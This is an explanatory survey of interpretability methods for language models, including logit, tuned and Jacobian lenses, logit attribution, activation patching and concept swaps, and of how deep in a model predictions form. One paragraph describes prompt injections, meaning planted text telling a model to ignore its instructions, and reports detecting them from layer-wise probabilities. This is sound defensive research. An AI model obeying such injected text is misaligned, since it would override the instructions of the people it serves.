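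Results from the Jacobian lens vary between models. In the smallest GPT-2, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that it ranked the correct answer around 11,000th in the first layers and reached a single-digit rank only at the last layer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested, on only twelve images, whether a lens could tell dogs from cats in the image regions passed to a language model. In one large model, the Jacobian lens could do so from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. Until about layer 45, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" even on regions showing cats, which suggests a general bias toward the word. In three smaller Qwen models, however, the logit lens gave the stronger signal in late layers.

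### How much of the smooth convergence is automatic?

Some of the smooth convergence that Belrose and colleagues report for the tuned lens would happen whatever the layers did. At the last hidden state, the logit lens is the same as the model's own output step, so its KL divergence from the model's output is zero. A tuned lens can also reach zero there by leaving the state unchanged. Since the early layers' predictions differ from the output, the divergence has to fall by the last hidden state, and experiments can only show how it falls across the layers.

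The logit lens could show a gradual approach to the output even if no layer improved a prediction, because the residual stream is a sum. If each of 48 layers added a random vector of the same length, unrelated to the text or to the other layers, these vectors would be nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity between the total after l layers and the final total would then be close to √(l/48), which is 0.5 after 12 layers, 0.71 after 24 and 0.87 after 36.

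The tuned lens adds another difficulty, because it is trained to predict the model's output. If the later layers always add (0, 3) to the state (1, 0), a tuned lens will learn to add (0, 3) too, and will give "dog" a probability of 0.88 from the start. This forecast is correct, but the state still favours "cat", and only the later layers make the answer "dog". The tuned lens therefore hides a change between layers that the logit lens would show. An early reading from a tuned lens is evidence that the output is predictable from the state, but testing whether the model already uses that prediction requires experiments that change the state.

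Gurnee and colleagues found a real case like this example. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix A_l had almost no effect. When they removed the constant b_l, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. They conclude that the tuned lens does not use the input in these layers. The hidden state still enters the formula, though, so their result shows only that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens does not depend on the input. An advantage that comes from adding the same vector in every context cannot be evidence of an early guess about a particular text.

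The tokens that appear in early readings fit this explanation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that very common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers. Most of the logit lens's top tokens in those layers are outside the 1,000 most common, as expected if they were drawn almost at random from a large vocabulary. The tuned lens's common tokens could reflect a first guess by the model or the average distribution that a translator learns to output when it can't extract much else.

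An untrained network with the same architecture would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a tuned lens on it and plot the KL divergence of the network's final distribution from the lens's reading at each layer. An untrained network's output may be close to uniform, so they would have to express each value as a fraction of the divergence at the first layer. If the curve had the same shape as in a trained model, the shape would reflect the repeated addition and the fitting of the lens rather than anything the model had learned. This baseline would not explain falling perplexity on real text, because an untrained network has no useful prediction to converge on.

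For the logit lens, a simpler baseline is to mix the first and last hidden states in varying proportions and decode the mixtures. In the three-word example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 3) is (1, 1.5), which gives "dog" a probability of 62%. Mixing therefore reproduces the change from "cat" to "dog" without using any intermediate layers. A real curve is informative where it differs from this baseline, for example if the divergence stays high for most of the network and then drops suddenly. The baseline suits the tuned lens less well, because even a small share of the final state contains the answer, and the lens could learn to amplify it.

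Belrose and colleagues mainly compare the two lenses with each other and trained models with other trained models, so their comparisons cannot show how much of the curve's shape is automatic. The results from Mamba and RWKV make it unlikely that the shape depends on attention, but they do not show whether it comes from training or from the residual stream, because all of these models are trained and have a residual stream.

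*On the Tip of the Tongue* measures how often the right answer could still be decoded when Qwen3-Base models got a question wrong. The logit lens recovered it in 27% to 33% of cases, and a tuned lens in 34% to 41%. A separately trained probe recovered it in 25% to 28%, but a control probe of the same kind, trained on randomised labels, still reached 12% to 14%. Almost half of the probe's apparent success could therefore arise without any real link to the answers.

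*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) distinguishes a correct prediction from one that only agrees with the model's output. The researchers gave six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose true next-token probabilities they could calculate. They measured how far the tuned lens's predictions were from those probabilities at each layer. Unlike the distance from the model's own output, this distance does not have to reach zero at the last layer.

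## Does the model use what a lens reads?

A lens can read information that later layers don't use, and it can miss information they depend on. Decoding alone can't show whether the model uses the information, because a decoder only has to find a pattern in the hidden state that correlates with the right answer. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

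The simplest such change is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower", after layer 20. Copying this state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied state therefore contains enough to change the answer. But patching moves the whole state, including everything the lens did not show, so it cannot show whether the part that the lens read as "Paris" made the difference.

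### Information that the answer does not need

Hidden states contain a lot of information with no obvious bearing on the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was in the picture. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict facts about the picture from the hidden states, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers, or from the highest logits at the final layer.

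Even if the question was about a blue sphere, a probe could recover the colours and number of the other objects from the hidden states with nearly perfect accuracy. Only the position of the sphere was harder to predict. A model doesn't need to count the other objects to say whether there is a blue sphere, although the count could be useful if the user asked a follow-up question.

The tuned lens's scores retained much of this information, even though there were only two per layer. The two final logits for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information about things that changed the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. With more of the final logits, a probe could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. These logits contained about as much information about the sphere as the same number of tuned-lens scores, but less about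 the background.

Information may change the output scores without affecting the answer. For example, the sphere's material can slightly shift the logits of dozens of other words without changing whether "yes" scores higher than "no". A causal test has to measure how an intervention changes the output, and its conclusion depends on which changes we count as use.

### Erasing the directions that a lens depends on

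Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same features of the hidden state as the model does. Their method, causal basis extraction, finds the directions that most affect the lens's output and then erases them in the model.

To erase a direction, they replace the state's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. Setting the component to zero instead could be misleading. Suppose the first coordinate in the three-word example is 1 on every input, and the current state is (1, 2). The coordinate carries no information about the input, but setting it to 0 would raise the probability of "dog" from 73% to 87%. Replacing it with its average, which is also 1, leaves the prediction unchanged.

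The influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the lens, is the average KL divergence between its outputs before and after the erasure:

σ(v; f) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))]

Here r(h, v) is the hidden state h with v erased. An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For each direction, Belrose and colleagues run the model up to the chosen layer, erase the direction at every token position, and run the remaining layers. The direction's influence on the model is the KL divergence between the normal output and the new one.

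At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, directions' influence on the tuned lens and their influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Directions with more influence on the lens nearly always had more influence on the model, and none had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on patterns unrelated to the model's output.

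The agreement was weaker for directions with almost no influence on the lens. Even these changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. The effects are small, but they suggest that the model depends on parts of the state that the lens hardly reads.

The correlation also does not show that later layers take the lens's prediction as their input. The residual stream carries a hidden state straight to the final sum, so erasing a direction can change the output even if no later layer reads it. In the three-word example, if the last layer added (0, 1) whatever it received, erasing the second coordinate of (1, 2) would still change the final logits. To test the refinement claim, researchers would have to separate the direction's direct effect on the output from its effect on later updates.

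Some of the correlation could also come from how much the state varies along each direction. Erasing a component that hardly varies barely changes the state, so it can have little effect on the output of the lens or the model. Measuring the same correlation for directions chosen only for their variance would help test this. If it were just as strong, the 0.89 would be weaker evidence that the model uses the features the lens has found.

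### Checking whether the lens and the output move together

A direction can have equal influence on the lens and the model but opposite effects. For example, erasing it might make "dog" more likely in the lens's distribution but less likely in the model's output. Belrose and colleagues therefore also measured stimulus-response alignment, which compares the change an intervention causes in the lens's distribution (the stimulus) with the change it causes in the model's final distribution (the response).

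They compare the changes in log-probabilities, so doubling a token's probability counts as the same change whether it starts at 1% or 10%. They give more weight to tokens that had a high probability before the intervention. The result is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the stimulus and response point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For the intervention, the researchers replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions at a layer with those from a randomly chosen other input. This keeps the components within the range the model normally produces. They changed one token position at a time.

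In Pythia 160M, the alignment increased toward the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The increase with depth is expected because fewer layers remain to change the effect, and at the last hidden state either lens can reproduce the model's output exactly. The tuned lens's advantage is more informative because that lens was trained only to match the output on ordinary states, yet it better predicted the direction of the response when the researchers altered the state. However, each lens had its own ten directions, so the tuned lens may have scored higher because the effects of its directions were easier to predict.

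Cosine similarity also does not measure the size of the changes. With a vocabulary of only "cat" and "dog", an intervention might double the odds of "dog" in the lens's prediction but raise them by only 1% in the model's output, and the alignment would still be 1. Alignment can therefore be high even when later layers undo most of a change, as long as they do not reverse it.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

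Direct logit attribution divides a final logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. Since the last hidden state is the sum of their outputs, the dot product of each output with a token's unembedding vector is that component's contribution to the token's logit. Using the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors instead gives each component's contribution to the difference between their logits.

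In the three-word example, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the direction that favours "dog" over "cat" is (−1, 1). The starting state (1, 0) contributes −1, the first update (0, 2) contributes 2, and the second update (0, 1) contributes 1. The total is 2, which is the difference between the final logits of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat".

A real model normalises the sum of the contributions before it computes the logits. The linear parts of this normalisation can be applied to each contribution separately, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this by folding them into the unembedding matrix. The remaining step divides by the size of the state, which depends on all the contributions together.

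Suppose the example divides each state by the root mean square of its coordinates. For the final state (1, 3), this is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. There are two obvious ways to attribute the result:

| Part of the final state | Without normalisation | Every part divided by 2.24 | Every part normalised by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (1, 0) | −1 | −0.45 | −1.41 |
| First update (0, 2) | 2 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
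| Second update (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Total | 2 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

The normalised model's true difference is 0.89, so only the shared divisor gives contributions that add up to the correct total. Normalising each part separately also gives both updates the same credit, although one is twice as long as the other. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applies the final normalisation to the outputs of individual heads, so methods like this need care.

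Attribution can also miss a layer's effect on the shared divisor. If a third layer adds (6, 6), its attributed contribution to the difference between the logits is zero, because it adds the same amount to both. But the final state becomes (7, 9), its root mean square rises to about 8.06, and dividing by this larger number reduces the difference from 0.89 to 0.25.

Attribution also counts only what a component adds directly to the logits. A head that brings "France" to the last position may add nothing directly to the "Paris" logit, even if a later MLP depends on "France" to retrieve the capital. Researchers therefore often combine attribution with an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes, as in Sudoku. According to direct logit attribution, one head lowered the logits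 of digits already present in a column and raised those of absent digits. The paper also measured the effect by replacing head outputs with their averages. For a head that specialises in columns 4 to 6, the resulting gap was 1.43 logits, compared with −0.17 in a control.

### When a later component erases an earlier one

Suppose one layer writes (0, 2) into the stream and a later layer reads this vector and adds (0, −2). Direct logit attribution gives the first layer a contribution of 2 toward "dog" and the second a contribution of −2. Both numbers are correct, but the −2 is not independent evidence against "dog", because the second layer is only removing what the first wrote. If the first layer had written nothing, the second would have added nothing, and the output would have been the same.

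Elhage and colleagues had seen hints that some neurons clear space in the residual stream in this way. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with 512 numbers in each hidden state. They tracked each component's output b through later states a with the projection ratio, a · b / ‖b‖². The ratio is 1 when the full output is still present along its original direction and 0 when none of it is.

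For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they removed about 91% of its output.

The later heads could have been writing the opposite vector for some unrelated reason. To test this, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the input that the later heads use to compute their value vectors, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the later heads were removing the vector because they had read it.

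The erasure distorted the attribution. Over 30 samples of text, Janiak and colleagues measured how much the first head and the erasing effect each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens. The correlation between the two contributions was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the first head seemed to contribute.

They then looked for prompts on which the attribution would be most misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". The first head's output points toward the unembedding vector for "bottom", so it receives a substantial share of the attribution. But its apparent contribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, across 300 random replacements, so the head was not responding to the prompt. The same test made a large difference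 for four other heads, chosen for having the highest attributions on this prompt and three similar ones.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their results do not establish how common erasure is in large models. But erasure is a problem for any lens. The logit lens sets all later updates to zero, including those that remove something written earlier. In GELU-4L, a reading after the second layer would include the first head's push toward "bottom", even though the next layer deletes most of it.

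Erasure is also hard to tell apart from correction. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* found that heads in the first layer of its model pushed toward the correct answer, while heads in the third layer pushed against it. The paper suggests that the first layer overshoots and the third corrects it. That would support refinement, but erasure to clear space could produce the same attributions. The GELU-4L experiment shows how to test whether the later heads react to the earlier output, but such a reaction would fit both explanations. Removing a component can also mislead, because other components may compensate.

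### Reading beyond the next token

The logit lens and the tuned lens both read a hidden state as a prediction of the next token, but later positions can also use the state. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B reveals about the tokens after the next one. They used linear maps, and also inserted the state into a different context and let the model continue. At some layers, they could predict the model's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy.

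Future tokens can be predictable from a state even if the model did not plan ahead. If the next token is "New", "York" is a reasonable guess for the one after it, so we have to compare the accuracy with that of guesses based on common word pairs. The experiment also shows only that another run can extract the future tokens from the state, not that the original run did.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of transplanting states. As Lincroft and colleagues describe it, the method generalises activation patching by decoding a state with an inspection prompt. For example, a researcher could insert the state at "Tower" into a prompt that asks for a description of a landmark, then read the model's reply. The model's own layers decode the state, so it doesn't have to be in the final layer's format, and the answer can be longer than one token. However, the inspection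 prompt also affects what the model does with the state. If the reply names the landmark's country, later layers can retrieve the country from the state, but they may not have done so in the original text.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues also looks past the next token, because its matrix J_l covers effects on later positions as well as the current one. The Jacobian ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t) is a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of the final state at position t′ per unit of change in each coordinate of the state at layer l and position t. Averaging these matrices over positions and texts gives

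J_l = E[∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t

The reading is then softmax(LayerNorm(J_l h) W_U).

The three-word example shows how the Jacobian lens differs from the other lenses. Suppose the later layers turn a state (x, y) into (x, y + 2x). A small increase in x raises the final second coordinate by twice as much, so J_l has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). For the state (1, 0), the logit lens reads "cat", but the Jacobian lens decodes J_l h = (1, 2), which gives "dog" a probability of 73%. If the later layers instead always add (0, 3), a small change in the state passes through unchanged, so J_l is the identity matrix and the Jacobian lens reads "cat", like the logit lens. A tuned lens would learn the constant and read "dog".

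Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on the context. If the later layers added (0, 2x) in half of all texts and (0, −2x) in the other half, the average would again be the identity. Gurnee and colleagues want this because they are looking for what a state generally makes the model more likely to output. But the average can poorly describe what the later layers do on a particular text.

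It is also unclear how far ahead the readings extend. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the Jacobian lens as an expectation over future readouts and conclude that it mainly captures short-horizon predictions, concentrated on a few concepts.

### Swapping a concept inside the model

The Jacobian lens gives every token a vector, which can be used to change the hidden state as well as to read it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the text nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the hidden state and left the rest of it unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

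The swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5, on 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements. Vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked less often on all three models. Erasing the Jacobian lens's vector on prompts of this kind changed the output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's vector.

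Part of this advantage comes from how the vectors are made. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a token's vector in the Jacobian lens is the direction that, to a first approximation, raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts, so changes along it should affect the output. But this would only explain why adding the vector for "ant" makes the model more likely to say "ant". To answer 6, later layers have to work out how many legs the animal has.

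The vector for "spider" might also contain some of the vector for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the animals with swaps of the answers at different depths. If the animal swap worked only because the animal vectors contained parts of the answer vectors, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The animal swap typically took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

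Another experiment tested whether the rest of the hidden state mattered as much. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into two parts, a combination of up to 25 Jacobian lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the larger remainder changed the answer in 28%. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens's coordinates for the concept at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect depended on later layers writing the concept back into the part that the lens reads.

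These experiments are stronger evidence of use than a correlation between two influences, because they predict which new answer the model will give. But the lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it cannot directly represent a concept such as "photosynthesis" if the tokeniser splits the word. Swaps also failed more often when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens's reading, and they worked poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

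The clearest evidence that a model doesn't always use what a lens reads comes from tests on eight short passages whose language was never named. On a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or detect a sentence in another language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

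Conversely, a test with line lengths showed that a model can use a quantity that the lens does not display, even when the lens can display it in another task. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length in some form, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When Claude had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap did not move the line breaks. The results come from only eleven passages.

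## At what depth does the prediction form?

If lens readings partly reflect what a model uses, they can help show how many layers it takes to form a prediction. Researchers have counted these layers for different kinds of words, easy and hard problems, misleading prompts and several languages. Most of them used a single lens, so it matters whether their results hold up with another lens or in experiments without one.

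### What a single neuron adds

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, started with the smallest steps of a prediction. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector v_i, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation m_i. The block's output is the sum of these products:

MLP(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …

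If we ignore normalisation, neuron i adds m_i (v_i · u_w) to the logit of word w, where m_i is the neuron's activation, v_i is its output weight vector, and u_w is the word's unembedding vector. Only m_i depends on the input, so we can rank the words that a neuron promotes without running the model. This amounts to applying the logit lens to a weight vector.

The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 words that each neuron promoted most. They matched 37% of the words in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM to a shared concept, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". The summed output of a whole MLP was harder to interpret. Excluding punctuation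 and function words, only 12% of its top words in GPT-2 fitted a concept.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether neurons mainly raise the right word's score or lower its rivals' scores. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at the ten neurons with the largest contributions in two cases. When a layer moved the word the model finally predicted into first place for good, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the strongest added 8.5. When a leading word lost first place, their average contribution to its logit was 0.1, with increases and decreases of similar size.

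The high scores for rising words are partly a result of selection, since a word that has just reached the top must have received a push from somewhere. The near-zero score for falling words is more informative, because even in the layers chosen for the largest falls, the strongest neurons hardly pushed the leading word down on balance, and it fell because other words overtook it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading word.

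Geva and colleagues took all these readings with the unembedding matrix and did not repeat them with a trained lens, but they did test some of them by intervention. They chose ten GPT-2 neurons whose top words expressed safety or politeness, fixed them at a high activation, and gave the model prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. For these neurons, at least, the top words predicted the effect on the output.

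WikiLM often reached its final prediction before the last layer. A simple rule based on typical groups of active neurons could stop the computation early and still produce the same word as the full model 94.1% of the time. In those cases, it saved an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers.

### When the top answer stops changing

Belrose and colleagues measure where the prediction forms in each example by its prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction no longer changes. In the three-word example, the readings are "cat", "dog" and "dog", so the prediction depth is 1. In the version with swapped coordinates, the logit lens gives a depth of 0, although the output is the same. Prediction depth therefore depends on both the model and the lens.

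Examples that a model learns late in training might also need more layers, as earlier research had found for image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B, which has 143 available versions saved during training. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the training step after which the model's top answer no longer changed. They calculated the Spearman correlation between this step and the prediction depth in the finished model.

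| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.498 | 0.277 |
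| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE (the same, with other texts) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The correlation between how late an example is learned and how many layers it needs is positive on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, but on only nine with the logit lens, which gives a clearly negative correlation on QQP. A researcher using only the logit lens on QQP would have concluded that late-learned examples need fewer layers. The tuned lens gives the higher correlation on eight tasks, but this is evidence for the tuned lens only if we already believe that late-learned examples need more layers.

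A question can also count as "learned" here even if the model answers it incorrectly. Pythia 12B got only 21.4% of the LogiQA questions right, and 53.0% on QNLI, where guessing would give about half. The correlation is between two measures of when an answer settles. If two options are nearly tied, a small change can reverse their order late in training and late in the network, even if the question takes no extra computation. Comparing only questions with a similar final gap between the top two options would help rule out near ties as the explanation for the correlation.

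### Better answers before the last layer

A model's final prediction can be less accurate than one it forms at an earlier layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that every positive review was labelled negative and vice versa. With 40 examples, the false labels reduced the accuracy of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, by 28 percentage points.

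They then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer, on 11 models and 14 datasets. In early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false labels. The two accuracies diverged at a certain layer, after which accuracy tended to rise with true labels and fall with false ones, a pattern they call overthinking. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Llama-2 7B was more accurate after layer 19 than at its final layer on all 14 datasets.

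To find the cause, they removed parts of the later layers from three models. The table gives the average accuracy in percent with false labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention removed | Only late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

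Removing whole layers is the same calculation as the logit lens, so those numbers depend on the lens. Removing only the attention blocks is a different test, because the state still passes through the later MLPs before the model decodes it. In GPT-J, removing only the attention blocks recovers the full ten points. In GPT-NeoX, no removal makes a difference larger than the error, so the average effect is weak.

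Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect in GPT-J to five attention heads, about 1% of its heads. When the model classifies a new text, these heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and raise the probability of those labels. Removing the five heads closed 38.9% of the gap between true and false labels on average, while removing five random heads barely reduced it. The researchers chose the heads using a toy dataset separate from the 14 tasks.

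The early advantage seems to depend on what the labels mean. When "A" and "B" replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review task, early readings were no better than chance. Early layers may therefore associate an admiring review with the word "positive" regardless of the labels on the examples in the prompt, while later attention heads copy the pattern from those examples. On this account, the late layers add new but false information.

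The result also held when Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. On SICK, a task about how two sentences relate, accuracy with false labels peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. The tuned lens is trained to imitate the final output, which should make it harder to find an early answer that the output contradicts.

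Belrose and colleagues then used the layer-by-layer probabilities to detect prompt injections, which are texts planted in the input that tell a model to ignore its instructions. They fitted outlier detectors to normal prompts for Pythia 12B and tested them on prompts with and without an injection. With tuned-lens probabilities, one detector scored 1.00 on five of nine tasks, where 0.5 is chance. With logit-lens probabilities, it scored between 0.61 and 1.00 on those five. But a method that used only the hidden state of one middle layer, without a lens, scored 1.00 on all five and on a sixth, so detecting injections on those tasks did not require the layer-by-layer predictions.

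### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found that the top prediction in Llama-2's middle layers can be in a different language from the final output. The training text for this family of models was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" for the model to translate. Llama-2 gave the right character, 花, but in the middle layers the logit lens ranked the English word "flower" first.

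The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, so that they could read the probability of each word directly. They tested models with 32, 40 and 80 layers on three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word and filling a gap in a sentence. In translation and gap-filling, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

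In the 80-layer model, the lens distribution was almost uniform up to layer 40, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. From layer 41 to 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits and English dominated. Chinese dominated in the last ten layers.

The detour through English was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. For German, French and Russian words, the English version still became probable first, but for Chinese words, the English and Chinese versions rose in probability together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization could explain this difference. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

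Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts shared between languages, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens because the model has seen so much English. Their account is an alternative to the popular explanation that such models think in English and translate at the last moment. To support it, they measured how closely the hidden states align with the token vectors overall. Up to layer 70, the alignment was only about 20% of that of a typical token. Most of the state therefore pointed in directions that hardly affect the logits, so it could represent much more than an English word.

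A small example shows why the lens can't settle the dispute. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let the unembedding vectors be (2, 1) for "flower" and (1, −1) for 花. The state (1, 0) represents the concept but no language, yet its logits are 2 and 1, so "flower" gets 73% of the probability. If a later layer adds (0, −2), the logits become 0 and 3, and 花 gets 95%. A state that represents English too, such as (1, 1), would also make "flower" the top token, and later layers could change it to the same final state.

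The tuned lens can't fairly test this finding either. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it learns to reproduce the final output, so it would hide the English stage they wanted to observe. The finding therefore rests on one lens. The Jacobian lens would be a better test than the tuned lens because it isn't fitted to the output.

Patching could separate the two explanations more directly. English uses "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment, while French uses "chauve-souris" for the animal and "batte" for the equipment. A researcher could take the middle-layer states from prompts that translate each French word and copy each into the same third prompt. If the model then named the animal in one case and the equipment in the other, the states would have to contain more than the English word.

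In the language swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, the language named in the lens reading did not control the language in which Claude continued the text. This is only some indirect causal evidence, from a different model and a different lens, but it is a reason not to infer a model's working language from the words a lens displays.

### Common words first

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* interprets the common tokens in early tuned-lens readings as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context and refines in later layers. The study applied the tuned lens across the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using prefixes of Wikipedia articles. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, but only about a third of the final predictions were among those ten. About 80%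 of these early choices changed by the last layer, and when the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most common, it almost always changed.

The study ran two tests of whether the common tokens come from the lens rather than from the model. One compared each token's average probability in the lens's output with its average in the model's output. The averages matched closely, but this does not rule out the lens as the source, because a lens that always gave the model's average output would match perfectly.

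In the other, better test, the researchers retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the influence of the token "the" on the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so its own frequency in the lens's training can't be the whole explanation. But the other common tokens kept their normal influence. If their unembedding vectors lie close to that of "the", training the lens to predict them would also raise the probability it gives to "the".

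Another argument in the study is that a bias from the training loss should appear at every layer, because every translator has the same loss. This doesn't follow, because a translator needs to default to common words only when the state contains little information about the next token, which is most likely in the first layers.

The study's own numbers give a better argument that the early readings could be real guesses, in the limited sense that they seem to use something about the input. If 80% of the early common-token choices change, 20% survive. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always read "the" would probably agree with the final prediction much less than 20% of the time. The early readings may use just the current token, since some words are usually followed by "of" or a comma. The logit lens does not show this pattern, probably because it decodes early states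 poorly, so the claim depends on one lens.

The same uncertainty affects its comparison of word types. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3 8B, both with 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. But if the lens outputs "the" for most early states, it will be right early whenever the answer is "the". The order was similar when counted from the last time a word entered the top ranks. This doesn't remove the problem, because a default output that happens to be right would also stay in the top ranks.

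Frequency explains the results on facts less clearly. When Pythia 6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to guess. One-token answers emerged around layer 15, well before the first token of longer answers. That difference disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact, so it may not mean that planning a longer answer generally takes more layers.

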